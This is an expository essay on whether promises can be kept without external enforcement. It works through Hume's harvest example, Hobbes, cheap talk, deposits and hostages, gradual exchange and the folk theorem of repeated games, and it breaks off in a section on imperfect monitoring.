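# Can promises be kept without external enforcement? Game-theoretic and philosophical accounts of commitment

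## What is a promise, and why is keeping one a problem when nobody enforces it?

A promise is an undertaking that one person, the promisor, gives to another, the promisee, about what the promisor will do later. People promise to repay loans and keep secrets, firms promise to deliver goods, and governments promise not to attack. The promisee usually has to act on the promise first, and the promisor may then do better by backing out. A court can sometimes enforce the promise, but very often none will, because the sum is too small to sue over or nobody could prove what happened. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain why a promise binds the person who makes it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, ask when a promisor who could get away with breach (failing to do what he promised, without the promisee's permission) will keep the promise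 anyway.

### Two farmers and a harvest

The classic example comes from the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours grow corn. One man's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other, and both know it. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no help in return if he works in his neighbour's field today, so he stays at home. The next day his neighbour leaves him to work alone too, and, in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests".

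Suppose that helping with the harvest lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other farmer's by 3. The first farmer is the promisee. His corn ripens second, so he has to help first. The second farmer is the promisor, who gets help today and has promised to give help tomorrow. We will call this the harvest game.

| What happens | First farmer (promisee) | Second farmer (promisor) |
|---|---|---|
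| Both help | 2 | 2 |
| First helps, second breaks his promise | −1 | 3 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |
| First stays at home, second helps anyway | 3 | −1 |

The numbers count labour and corn and nothing else. They leave out guilt, affection and any thought of next year.

We can work out what two such farmers will do by starting with the last decision. If the first farmer has helped, the second gets 2 by keeping his word and 3 by staying at home, so he stays at home. He would also stay at home if the first hadn't helped, since he would then get 0 rather than −1. The first farmer can predict this, so he knows he will get −1 if he helps and 0 if he doesn't, and he doesn't help. Reasoning from the last move back to the first in this way is called backward induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* finds it in Hume's own telling.

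The promise does not change the payoffs. The second farmer may have made it sincerely, but when the day comes he still gets 3 by breaking it and only 2 by keeping it. Both men therefore end with 0 when each could have had 2, so the promisor would be better off if he were unable to break his word.

The first farmer doesn't need to be certain that his neighbour will keep the promise, though. If he puts the probability at *p*, helping is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 to him, which is better than staying at home if *p* is above one third. The promise fails only because *p* is zero when these payoffs alone determine what the neighbour does.

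### Equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe the result as an equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan for whatever the other player might do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing his own while the others keep theirs. The second farmer has four possible plans: always help, never help, do as the first farmer did, or do the opposite. Doing as the first farmer did matches his promise. If the first farmer helps and the second follows that plan, both get 2, but the second could get 3 by switching to never helping, so this isn't an equilibrium. The only equilibrium among the eight possible pairings is the one in which the first farmer doesn't help and the second plans never to help.

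A stricter test is often necessary, because some Nash equilibria rest on bluffs. Suppose the second farmer announces that, if he gets no help today, he will trample his neighbour's field, which would leave the neighbour worse off by 2 and himself by 1. If the neighbour takes this plan as given, he does best to help, since he loses 1 by helping, with no help in return, but would lose 2 by refusing. The second farmer has no reason to change his plan either, since he gains 3 and never has to trample anything, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the neighbour did refuse, the second farmer would lose 1 and gain nothing by trampling the field, so he wouldn't do it. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that nobody gain by departing from his plan at any point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The promise "Help me and I will help you" fails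 the same test, because keeping it, like carrying out the threat, would leave the speaker worse off when the time came.

If the two farmers must choose at the same time, the harvest game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever his accomplice does. The order of the payoffs defines the game: exploiting a helper (here 3) beats mutual help (2), which beats mutual refusal (0), which beats helping someone who gives nothing back (−1). Withholding help is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other farmer does.

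The difference in timing matters a good deal for promises. In the simultaneous game, trust alone achieves nothing, because a farmer who is certain of his neighbour's help still gains by withholding his own. In Hume's version, the first farmer has no dominant choice. He refuses only because he expects the promisor not to help in return. If he had good reason to expect that help, he would gladly help first, and the harvest would come in.

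### Promises and their near relations

A promise differs from a prediction and from a statement of intention. "I expect I'll be in your field by noon" is a prediction, and if it turns out false, the speaker was just wrong. "I mean to help you" reports an intention, which the speaker may drop with or without a good reason. Hume holds that a resolution by itself imposes no obligation, but that someone who promises both expresses a resolution and exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails.

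The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) picks out two features that set promissory obligation apart from most moral duties. People take it on voluntarily, and they owe it to the particular person they promised, whereas the duty not to injure runs to everybody. That second feature explains release. A man can cancel his own plan by changing his mind, but only the promisee can let him off a promise. (Where the duty comes from is much disputed. One family of theories traces it to the expectations that a promisor raises, and critics such as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz object that this blurs promising into advising and warning.)

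The political scientist Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes, *credible commitments*, define a threat as a pledge to penalize someone who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward someone who acts in accordance with them. Both have the same strategic weakness, as in the example of the trampled field, because the speaker may not want to follow through. However, a threat that works does not have to be carried out, while a promise that works does. They also differ morally, since people can complain about a broken promise but not about a threat that was never carried out.

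"Contract" is harder to define. Lawyers have traditionally kept the word for agreements that a court would enforce, and the common law generally requires the promisee to give something in exchange, so a bare promise of a gift doesn't qualify. The economist Joel Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, uses it more broadly, for any agreement that the parties intend to have enforced. He divides a contract into an external part, which tells an outside enforcer when to intervene, and an internal part, which records what the parties have agreed to do themselves. Whether an agreement is a contract doesn't depend on its being written down. Many long, detailed documents would be unenforceable in court, as Watson points out, and courts uphold some quite casual agreements. The second farmer's promise might be a contract in a country with courts, but in Hume's story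 it is only a promise.

### Hobbes on the weakness of words

Almost ninety years before Hume, Thomas Hobbes concluded that people without a government can't safely rely on such promises. Chapter 14 of his *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, discusses covenants, his word for agreements that leave at least one side to perform later. He argues that when the parties have no common power over them, whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy", because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without fear of some coercive power. If neither side has performed yet, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. When a common power can compel both sides to perform, that suspicion is no longer reasonable, so the party who agreed to go first must do so.

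This excuses the first farmer from starting. It doesn't excuse a second farmer who has already received the first's help from returning it, and in the next chapter Hobbes argues against a "Foole" who thinks otherwise. Hobbes names two other supports for promises, fear of the consequences of breaking one's word and pride in appearing not to need to break it, but he thinks pride is too rare to count on. People with no government can then only swear an oath and hope the other person fears God.

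Hume saw the same problem but expected people to solve it themselves. They learn to do services for others they don't care about because they foresee a service in return and want the exchange to continue. Later writers have gone further. The law professor Robert Ellickson, in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, calls the belief that law is the main source of order "legal centralism" (a label he takes from Oliver Williamson) and thinks it deeply misleading. The economist Peter Leeson, in *Contracts without Government*, argues that cooperation and exchange need no third-party enforcement, coercive or otherwise. Hobbes is right about the harvest game as it stands, since two farmers who care only for corn and will never meet again lose their harvests. His critics get cooperation by adding something to the game, such as another season or neighbours who talk.

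### What counts as external enforcement

External enforcement means that a third party can compel performance or punish breach. If a court in the harvest game takes 1.5 from a farmer who breaks his promise, he gets 1.5 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it, so he keeps it. The first farmer foresees this and helps. Any fine above 1 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. If the court catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be above 2.

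Courts can act only on what they can establish. Watson distinguishes what the parties can observe from what is verifiable, meaning available to the outside enforcer. Suppose the second farmer turns up but does no work all afternoon. Both men know it, but a judge may have no way to find out. Stephan Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, adds that courts make mistakes, that using them is expensive, and that people never file some cases. So promises without external enforcement are common in well-governed countries too.

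Even when no court will act, the second farmer may suffer for breaking his promise. He may feel guilty or hate to think of himself as a cheat. The first farmer may retaliate, most simply by never helping him again. Other people who hear of it may gossip or refuse to deal with him, each for their own reasons and without coordination. Ellickson classifies social control in a similar way, into the actor's self-sanction, self-help by the person wronged, and the reactions of outsiders, among whom he separates diffuse social forces from organisations and governments. In the harvest game, any of these is enough to deter breach if it lowers the promisor's payoff by more than 1, and several smaller ones can add up to that. An agreement is self-enforcing when such consequences make keeping it each party's best choice, given what the others will do and with no outside enforcer.

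Panther notes that lawful retaliation and shunning work only on someone who has something to lose that the law doesn't guarantee him. One example is a neighbour's future goodwill, though a man who is leaving the district tomorrow has none at stake.

A private organisation, such as a guild, that can fine or expel a member for breaking his word is an external enforcer, even though it isn't a state. The New York Diamond Dealers Club runs its own arbitration panels for disputes between members. FIFA, the world football federation, banned the striker Luis Suárez for four months and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs for biting an opponent at the 2014 World Cup, when no prosecutor had acted and, as Ellickson observes, no opponent had taken revenge. Such organisations may still depend on the law. Barak Richman, in *Norms and Law*, criticises scholars for confusing social pressure that works because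 credible legal rights support it with order that does without the law. The diamond panels have some legal backing, since American courts usually defer to such arbitrations.

A rating site that only publishes customers' reports works through reputation, because the punishment comes from strangers who each decide to shop elsewhere. Once the site suspends a seller for cheating, it is an external enforcer. An escrow service, which holds money or goods until both sides have done their part, is also an external enforcer, but with a very narrow power. For example, the second farmer could leave something worth 1.5 to him with the village miller and get it back only after he has helped.

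But then the farmers have to trust the miller. Watson concedes in a footnote that all enforcement is at some level self-enforcement, because judges and bailiffs have incentives of their own, and that the model treats them as external for convenience. Adding a court to the harvest game therefore raises the same problem again, because the court also needs a reason to keep its word.

### Will he come, and must he?

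Whether the second farmer will turn up tomorrow depends on his incentives and character, but whether he must, and why, is a moral question. Someone may keep a promise he has no duty to keep, or have a duty to keep one that nobody can enforce. Hume thinks that a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee owes the money, while a man who promises money to a robber does not, though both promise out of fear. Hobbes thinks the robber's victim is also bound, until the civil law discharges him. Whichever of them is right, the victim may well pay if the robber can find him. Philosophers have long used another example against utilitarians, in which someone on a desert island makes a promise to a companion who then dies. Nobody else knows of the promise or can punish a breach, yet to many people it still seems wrong to break it.

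The questions are connected, because a person who believes he has a duty to keep his word may keep it for that reason, and the promisee can count on that motive. Hume thought self-interest came first and the moral feeling developed later. But showing that it would be foolish to break a promise doesn't show that it would wrong anyone. And the first farmer can be sure that his neighbour ought to help him tomorrow, yet still stay at home today because he doubts that the neighbour will come.

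## Can talk or self-binding make a promise credible?

The second farmer can say anything he likes about tomorrow. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. They bind nobody, the listener can't check them, and they don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such messages can still be worth believing, because people act on what they hear and a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from the listener's mistake. So a listener has to ask what the speaker stands to gain from being believed.

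### When words are enough

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together tonight. The town has three good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the one by the station, while eating apart is worth zero or less. As they get into their separate cars, Susan says she is going to the second restaurant.

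Roberto has two good reasons to believe her. First, if she were going somewhere else, she would want him to go there too, so she wants him to believe the message only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling. Second, once she thinks he believes her, she expects him to be at the second restaurant, so she wants to go there too. This makes the message self-committing, which means that if the listener believes it, the speaker wants to do what she said. (Formally, the announced act and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium of the game without talk.) Roberto drives to the second restaurant, and both get 3.

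Roberto can rationally ignore Susan. If he ignores everything she says, she might as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind. Farrell and Rabin reply that people who think this way tend to end up alone. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

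Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can also be informative when interests only partly overlap. A job applicant, for example, may want to seem slightly more able than she is. An employer can't rely on her to give an exact figure for her ability, because she would inflate it. But he may be able to rely on her choice among a few broad descriptions, if the next one up would get her a job she couldn't do. The more she wants to exaggerate, the vaguer her statements have to be to remain credible.

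### The stag hunt and the harvest

A promise is harder to believe when the speaker would want to be believed whether or not she meant to keep it. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0, while the other has the rabbits to herself and gets 8. Artemis promises to hunt stag. Even if she plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 rather than 7 if Calliope hunts stag.

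Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling. Even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the promise therefore gives Calliope no information. Calliope also has a lot to lose by trusting it, so hunting stag is her better choice only if she thinks there is more than a seven in eight chance that Artemis will join her.

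Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the two hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. Timing is one reason to agree with them. If Artemis has already set her rabbit snares when she speaks, Aumann is right, because she would promise the stag whether or not she had set them. If she hasn't yet decided and is confident that Calliope will believe her, she has no reason to lie, since she then prefers to hunt the stag herself. But if she doubts that Calliope will believe her, Aumann's worry returns, because she will hunt rabbits and still promise the stag on the off chance of getting 8. *Cheap Talk* also gives an example from business. One firm's proposal that both cut output has the same weakness as Artemis's promise, yet antitrust law discourages such conversations. How much talk helps is a question for experiment, and *Pre-Play Communications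 and Credibility* reports a test of Aumann's conjecture.

The second farmer's promise in the harvest game is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. If his neighbour believes him and helps, he gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by helping, so the promise isn't self-committing. If his neighbour doesn't believe him, he gets nothing. He therefore wants to be believed whether or not he means to keep his promise, and since an honest man and a cheat would both make it, it isn't self-signalling.

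The hunters could both do well if each trusted the other. In the harvest game, however, a player who fully trusts the other to cooperate gains by cheating, so more talk doesn't help. Farrell and Rabin reach the same result for the prisoner's dilemma, but add that people who play it for moderate stakes often behave as if they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates. The true payoffs for people with that preference include the value they place on cooperating as well as the corn.

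### Gaining by giving up an option

The second farmer could instead try to change what he will want or be able to do tomorrow. If he made it impossible for himself to stay at home, his neighbour would help and both would get 2. He would give up the chance of getting 3, but that chance was worth nothing to him, since no neighbour who knew he could stay at home would help him.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) built a theory of bargaining on this paradox. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller must be able to see the bet, and it must be hard to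 undo. Otherwise, as Schelling points out, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from it.

Making a promise also requires the power to bind oneself. Textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the right to be sued. Schelling describes the second as the power to make a promise, since nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be taken to court. He also notes that a promisee can always release the promisor, whereas the house buyer's bet is useless if the seller can cancel it.

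Some commitment devices physically remove the tempting option. Two countries that agree not to make military use of an island may have to make the island useless. Two thieves can tear the treasure map in half, or one can carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Such devices work well for promises to leave something alone or to act together. They help the second farmer much less, because destroying something tonight won't make him work in his neighbour's field tomorrow. Computer programs that can read each other's code before they act are better placed. The farmer will usually have to leave himself free to break his word and arrange to lose something if he does.

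Schelling counts any excess in a promise as waste, because a successful promise, unlike a successful threat, has to be carried out. The first farmer, for example, will help if his chance of being repaid is above one third. If the second could bind himself to toss a coin and help only on heads, the first would still expect to gain 0.5, and the second would expect 2.5 instead of the 2 he would get by promising certain help. The farmer who threatened to trample his neighbour's field could have threatened ten times the damage and been no worse off, provided his neighbour believed him and nothing set the threat off by accident. Schelling's example of such an accident is a watchdog that bites people who aren't trespassing.

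### Putting down a deposit

A deposit combines the two. The second farmer backs his promise with a threat against himself, because he loses the deposit only if he breaks his word. The deposit works on him as a court's fine would. He gains 1 from breach, so any deposit above 1, say 1.5, is enough. The same promise is now self-committing.

The sociologist Raub (2009) gives the general rule in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. Social scientists use "hostage" for anything of value that someone puts at risk as security, whether or not it is a person. If *T* is what the promisor gets by breaking his word, *R* what he gets by keeping it, and *K* what the hostage is worth to him, the promise holds when *K* is greater than *T* − *R*. In the harvest game he ends with 2 if he posts a hostage and 0 if he doesn't, so he would post one without being forced, as long as the trouble and expense of arranging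 it came to less than 2.

As Raub observes, this simple model oddly implies that the promisor should be willing to post a hostage of any value, since he is sure to get it back. Real deposits are modest, and one reason is that a promisor can lose his deposit through no fault of his own. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the second farmer will be too ill to help and will lose his deposit. With a deposit of 1.5, his expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95, ignoring the harm of the illness itself. With a deposit of 30, it is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 27 = −0.9. He would do better to lose his harvest than to post that much, and the same is true of any deposit above 21.

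A hostage can deter someone from breaking a promise, but it can also compensate the other party or signal the promiser's intentions. Raub considers an employer who pays to train someone who may then leave for a better offer. The employee might sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he quits early. He might also buy a house near his work, so that leaving would mean the expense and upheaval of another move. Both make him less likely to leave, but only the contract compensates the employer if he does. The employer may still infer from the house that he plans to stay, since a man who expected an offer from another city would probably have kept renting.

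### Who holds the deposit?

Suppose the deposit is cash and the first farmer holds it. Once both have helped, the first farmer gets 2 by returning the money and 3.5 by keeping it, so he will keep it. The second farmer foresees this. Since he will lose his 1.5 either way, he does better to stay at home after receiving help, which leaves him with 1.5 rather than 0.5. The first farmer foresees that too, so his best course is to keep the money and not help, which gives him 1.5. That would leave the second farmer with −1.5, so he never hands over the deposit. The deposit only replaces the second farmer's doubtful promise to help with the first farmer's doubtful promise to return the money.

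Schelling suggests letting a third person whom both trust, such as the village miller, hold the stakes. The economist Oliver Williamson looked for a way to do without the third person, first in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, and then in a book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He considers a supplier who can make a product cheaply only by buying equipment that will lose its value if the customer cancels. In theory, the ideal security is a sum of money equal to the supplier's loss, because the customer will then cancel only when he has good reason to. But Williamson (1985) describes several ways a supplier who holds the money might keep it. The supplier can provoke a breach while following the letter of the contract, for instance by withholding information. He can claim to have invested more than he did. And since no contract covers everything, he can haggle over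 the gaps.

The remedy is a hostage that is worth a great deal to the giver and very little to the holder. Williamson writes that a king who loves his two daughters equally, and has to send one as proof of good faith, is "better advised to offer the ugly one". In the harvest game, the second farmer might hand over a portrait of his grandfather that is worth 1.5 to him and nothing to anyone else. He would want it back badly enough to help, and his neighbour would gain nothing by keeping it.

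One difficulty with this, which Schelling had already seen, is that the king's enemy can't know the king's feelings and may suspect that he dislikes the girl. Similarly, the first farmer may wonder whether anybody really misses the portrait. A reader's online summary of *Credible Commitments* dismisses Williamson's whole argument because of a second difficulty. The holder will return the hostage only if he wants to when the time comes, and handing it over doesn't settle whether he will want to.

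The objection is decisive against a cash deposit but only partly works against the portrait. A neighbour who doesn't care whether he keeps the portrait loses nothing by returning it if the second farmer helps and keeping it if the second farmer breaks his promise, so that plan can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. But the neighbour would also lose nothing by always keeping it or always returning it, and if the second farmer expects either, the portrait no longer gives him a reason to help. Raub avoids the problem by assuming that the promisor loses the hostage if and only if he abuses the other's trust.

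A hostage that nobody has to hand back is safer, because breach destroys its value automatically. The employee's house near his work comes close to this, since leaving the job makes him sell up and move. In Williamson's version, both parties invest in specialised equipment that is worth little outside their dealings with each other. Each then suffers if the relationship ends, and neither can take the other's security. But such investments bind only people who still have business to do together, so they would not bind the two farmers, who have just one harvest.

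### Borrowed enforcement

Many commitment devices that look private need a court to enforce them. Schelling himself says that the house buyer's bet depends on whether the law enforces bets. A contract to repay the cost of training also needs a court. Arbitrators and trusted holders of deposits are external enforcers too.

The law can also support a promise that no court would uphold. Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his prisoner, but only if the prisoner can credibly promise not to talk. The prisoner could confess to a crime of his own, or commit one while the kidnapper watches, and so give the kidnapper a means of ruining him. This arrangement works because the police would act on what the kidnapper could tell them, so the promise depends on the state even though the state wants it broken.

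By the same logic, governments can weaken promises by withdrawing their help. Under Prohibition, liquor sellers in the United States couldn't protect their labels in court, and according to Schelling only the bigger gangs could guarantee the quality of what they sold. Criminals sometimes enforced promises when the government didn't. Schelling cites a 1929 report that a price-fixing organisation in a garment trade paid to have price-cutters' premises blown up.

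The torn map needs no outsider, and neither does the portrait if the neighbour can be relied on to give it back. The house near work needs a legal system that protects ownership, but no court has to decide whether its owner kept his word.

### Small steps and the last step

Two people can make an exchange safer by splitting it into parts, which requires neither a deposit nor anyone to hold it. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays the full amount first may be cheated. But if they take turns making small payments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither has more than one small payment at risk.

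If both cornfields stay ripe for several days, the farmers can divide each man's work into five equal visits and take turns. Each visit lowers the helper's payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 0.6. If the neighbour doesn't return the first visit, the farmer who made it loses 0.2, instead of the 1 he would have lost by doing all the work at once.

But both men know which visit is the last. After the first farmer has made his fifth, the second saves 0.2 by skipping his own and loses nothing, because he has no more visits to receive. The first farmer can work this out, so he doesn't make his fifth visit. That leaves the second with no reason to make his fourth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier visit, so neither man makes any. Smaller steps don't prevent this. Even with a thousand visits each, skipping the last would save something, so a man who cares only about his payoff would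 skip it.

Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, avoid this unravelling by assuming instead that at least one party won't cheat for a very small gain, perhaps because he dislikes breaking a promise or would be embarrassed to look greedy. If the second farmer won't cheat for gains of 0.2 or less, he makes his last visit. Knowing this, the first farmer makes his own fifth visit, and the same reasoning that unravelled the exchange now leads both farmers to make every earlier visit.

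Equal steps are wasteful, though. Martin and Schlag work backwards from the end, making the last step small enough that nobody would bother to skip it and each earlier step as large as the remaining benefits will support. The farmers can manage with four visits instead of ten:

| Visit | Who helps | Share of the day's work | Cost to him | Value of what he still has to come, less any later work of his own |
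|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First farmer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Second farmer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | First farmer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Second farmer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

At each of the first three visits, the helper still stands to gain more than he gives up by helping. Only the fourth visit depends on the second farmer not caring about a difference of 0.2.

Many ordinary exchanges work this way. A ferryman who is paid in advance has no reason to row, but if he waits until they land, his passenger has no reason to pay. So the ferryman rows across, the passenger pays while still in the boat, and the ferryman then lets him off, which takes almost no effort. Similarly, a car buyer may receive the official papers, send the money, and then get the key. The method fails when the final act can't be made trivial, or when the person performing it would cheat for any gain at all.

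In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder remove the last step. Their seller makes a series of smaller and smaller investments, and the buyer repays each one for fear of losing the next. Nobody has to accept being slightly worse off, because there is always another investment to lose. Martin and Schlag object that this takes infinitely many investments and that the seller never quite delivers the whole good.

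## When does the prospect of dealing again keep a promise?

Pitchford and Snyder's buyer repays each investment because he wants the next one. Two farmers who stay neighbours are in a similar position because corn ripens every year. Suppose they play the harvest game once a season, the same man always helps first, and after each harvest they play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. If another season is certain but the second farmer cares less about next year than about this one, δ can instead stand for the weight he gives to next year's payoff, and the arithmetic is the same.

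### How likely another season has to be

Suppose the first farmer helps every year until his neighbour breaks his promise, and then never helps again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. The second farmer, who has just received help, can keep his word this year and every year after, which is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If he stays at home instead, he gets 3 this year and nothing afterwards. He keeps his promise if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, that is, if δ is at least 1/3. Putting off the breach doesn't help him, because he will face the same comparison next year.

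This condition is easy to meet. Two farmers with a one-in-three chance of another season after each one will share only one and a half seasons on average, counting the present one.

The threat to stop helping is credible, unlike the threat to trample a neighbour's field. After a breach, each man expects the other to stay at home, so each would lose 1 by helping. Neither man gains by departing from the plan at any point, so the plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

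We can also compare the 1 that the second farmer saves by staying at home with the future he gives up, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). This is 2 if δ is 0.5 and 18 if δ is 0.9. The future works like a hostage, except that nobody has to hold it, because breaking the promise destroys it automatically. If a bad back made this year's work cost him 2.5 instead of 1, he would break his promise if δ were 0.5 and keep it if δ were 0.9.

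The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Suppose the farmers go back to helping each other after one season at home. If the second farmer breaks his word, he loses 2 next season, which is worth 2δ to him today. With δ = 0.5 that loss is exactly 1, just enough to deter him. With δ = 0.4 it is 0.8, so he would break his word. Two seasons at home would deter him, because he would lose 2 × (0.4 + 0.16) = 1.12. At δ = 0.35 it takes three seasons, and at exactly 1/3 only a permanent end to cooperation would deter him.

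### What the folk theorem proves

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition could support cooperation in a very wide range of games, but nobody had published the result, so they called it the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version that uses the same kind of threat as the first farmer's. Suppose the players can achieve average payoffs that make each of them better off than in some equilibrium of the game played once. If they care enough about the future, the endlessly repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those averages, supported by the threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium for good if anyone deviates.

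Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allowed harsher punishments. With two players, the agreement needs only to give each more than his minimax payoff, the lowest the other can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. After any departure from the agreement, both players hold each other down for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperation. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again from the beginning, which gives each player a reason to punish even when doing so lowers his immediate payoff. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition so that the others can reward those who carried out a punishment.

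In the harvest game, each farmer can guarantee himself 0 by staying at home, so the theorem covers every arrangement that gives both farmers more than 0 on average. One such arrangement is helping each other every year. In another, the first farmer helps every year and the second helps only every other year, which gives them averages of about 0.5 and 2.5, as Schelling's coin toss would. Both arrangements are equilibria if the farmers are patient enough, and so is the second with the roles reversed. Never helping is an equilibrium however patient they are, because a farmer who expects no help in any season only loses by giving it.

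So the folk theorem shows that a promise can be self-enforcing, but not that the farmers will reach the equilibrium in which they keep it. Talking beforehand may decide whether they do. Economists usually focus on the good equilibria of a repeated game, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, observe that this seems to assume some negotiation before play starts.

The second farmer's promise is more believable than it was with a single harvest. With δ = 0.5 and a neighbour who plays grim trigger, keeping it is worth 4 and breaking it is worth 3, so the promise is now self-committing but still not self-signalling, like Artemis's promise to hunt stag. The first farmer also needs less trust than before. If he thinks his neighbour will keep his word with probability *p*, helping is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), because he can stop after one bad season. That is positive if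 *p* is above one fifth, compared with one third for a single harvest.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, though that alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

### When both know which season is the last

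If the farmers know they will have exactly ten harvests, the promise unravels from the tenth season back to the first, as the exchange of equal visits did. A continuation probability avoids this because the farmers never know that a season will be the last.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that slight doubt about whether the other player is selfish can sustain cooperation at least until near the end, even when both players know which round is the last. Suppose one farmer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that his neighbour always returns help. The neighbour is in fact selfish, but if he breaks his word early on, he gives himself away and gets no more help, so he does better to return help for a while.

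We can work out for how long, if both men value every season equally. In the last season a selfish man stays at home, so the first farmer helps only if he thinks the chance that his neighbour is reliable is at least one third. Suppose that with two seasons left his estimate is below one third. A selfish neighbour can't plan to keep his word for certain, because keeping it would then be no evidence of reliability and would earn him nothing. He can't plan to break it for certain either, because keeping it would then convince the first farmer that he was reliable, and he would get 3 next year for an effort of 1. He therefore keeps it just often enough that keeping it raises the first farmer's estimate to exactly one third.

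If the estimate starts at one ninth, it has to triple. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of his keeping the promise, counting both sorts of man, is then one third, which is just enough for the first farmer to help. An estimate of one ninth is therefore enough with two seasons left, one twenty-seventh is enough with three, and so on. Starting from one tenth, the promise is completely safe until the last three seasons, whether the farmers have ten harvests or a hundred.

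Kreps and his colleagues studied the harder case in which both players move at once. One player may be able to play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. With the harvest payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that the player is limited in this way, their formula guarantees that a selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 52 rounds remain. Cooperation can last longer than the formula guarantees. In one of their examples, the guarantee ends when ten rounds are left, but cheating would begin only in the last round.

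The players may cooperate even if neither is fooled. Suppose one player is selfish and the other knows it, but the selfish player isn't sure she knows. He imitates a tit-for-tat player, hoping to deceive her, and she pretends to be deceived because she gains from his cooperation.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in an experiment and judged it a good predictor of how people played. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible again. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this can happen even if the number of rounds is only slightly short of common knowledge. The number is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

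Still, it matters what the players are unsure about. Kreps and his colleagues find that if the only doubt is whether the other player enjoys mutual cooperation, both players must have this doubt for cooperation to occur, and even then they may never cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin show that assuming a small chance of the right kind of irrational behaviour can support any two-player outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. A little doubt therefore solves the problem of the last season, but it does not determine which equilibrium the players will choose.

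### Punishing a promise that was kept

So far each farmer has seen what the other did. Suppose instead that the first farmer is away while his neighbour works, and when he returns he sees only whether the corn is in. Even when the neighbour comes, a storm ruins the corn one time in ten, and the first farmer cannot tell this from a breach.

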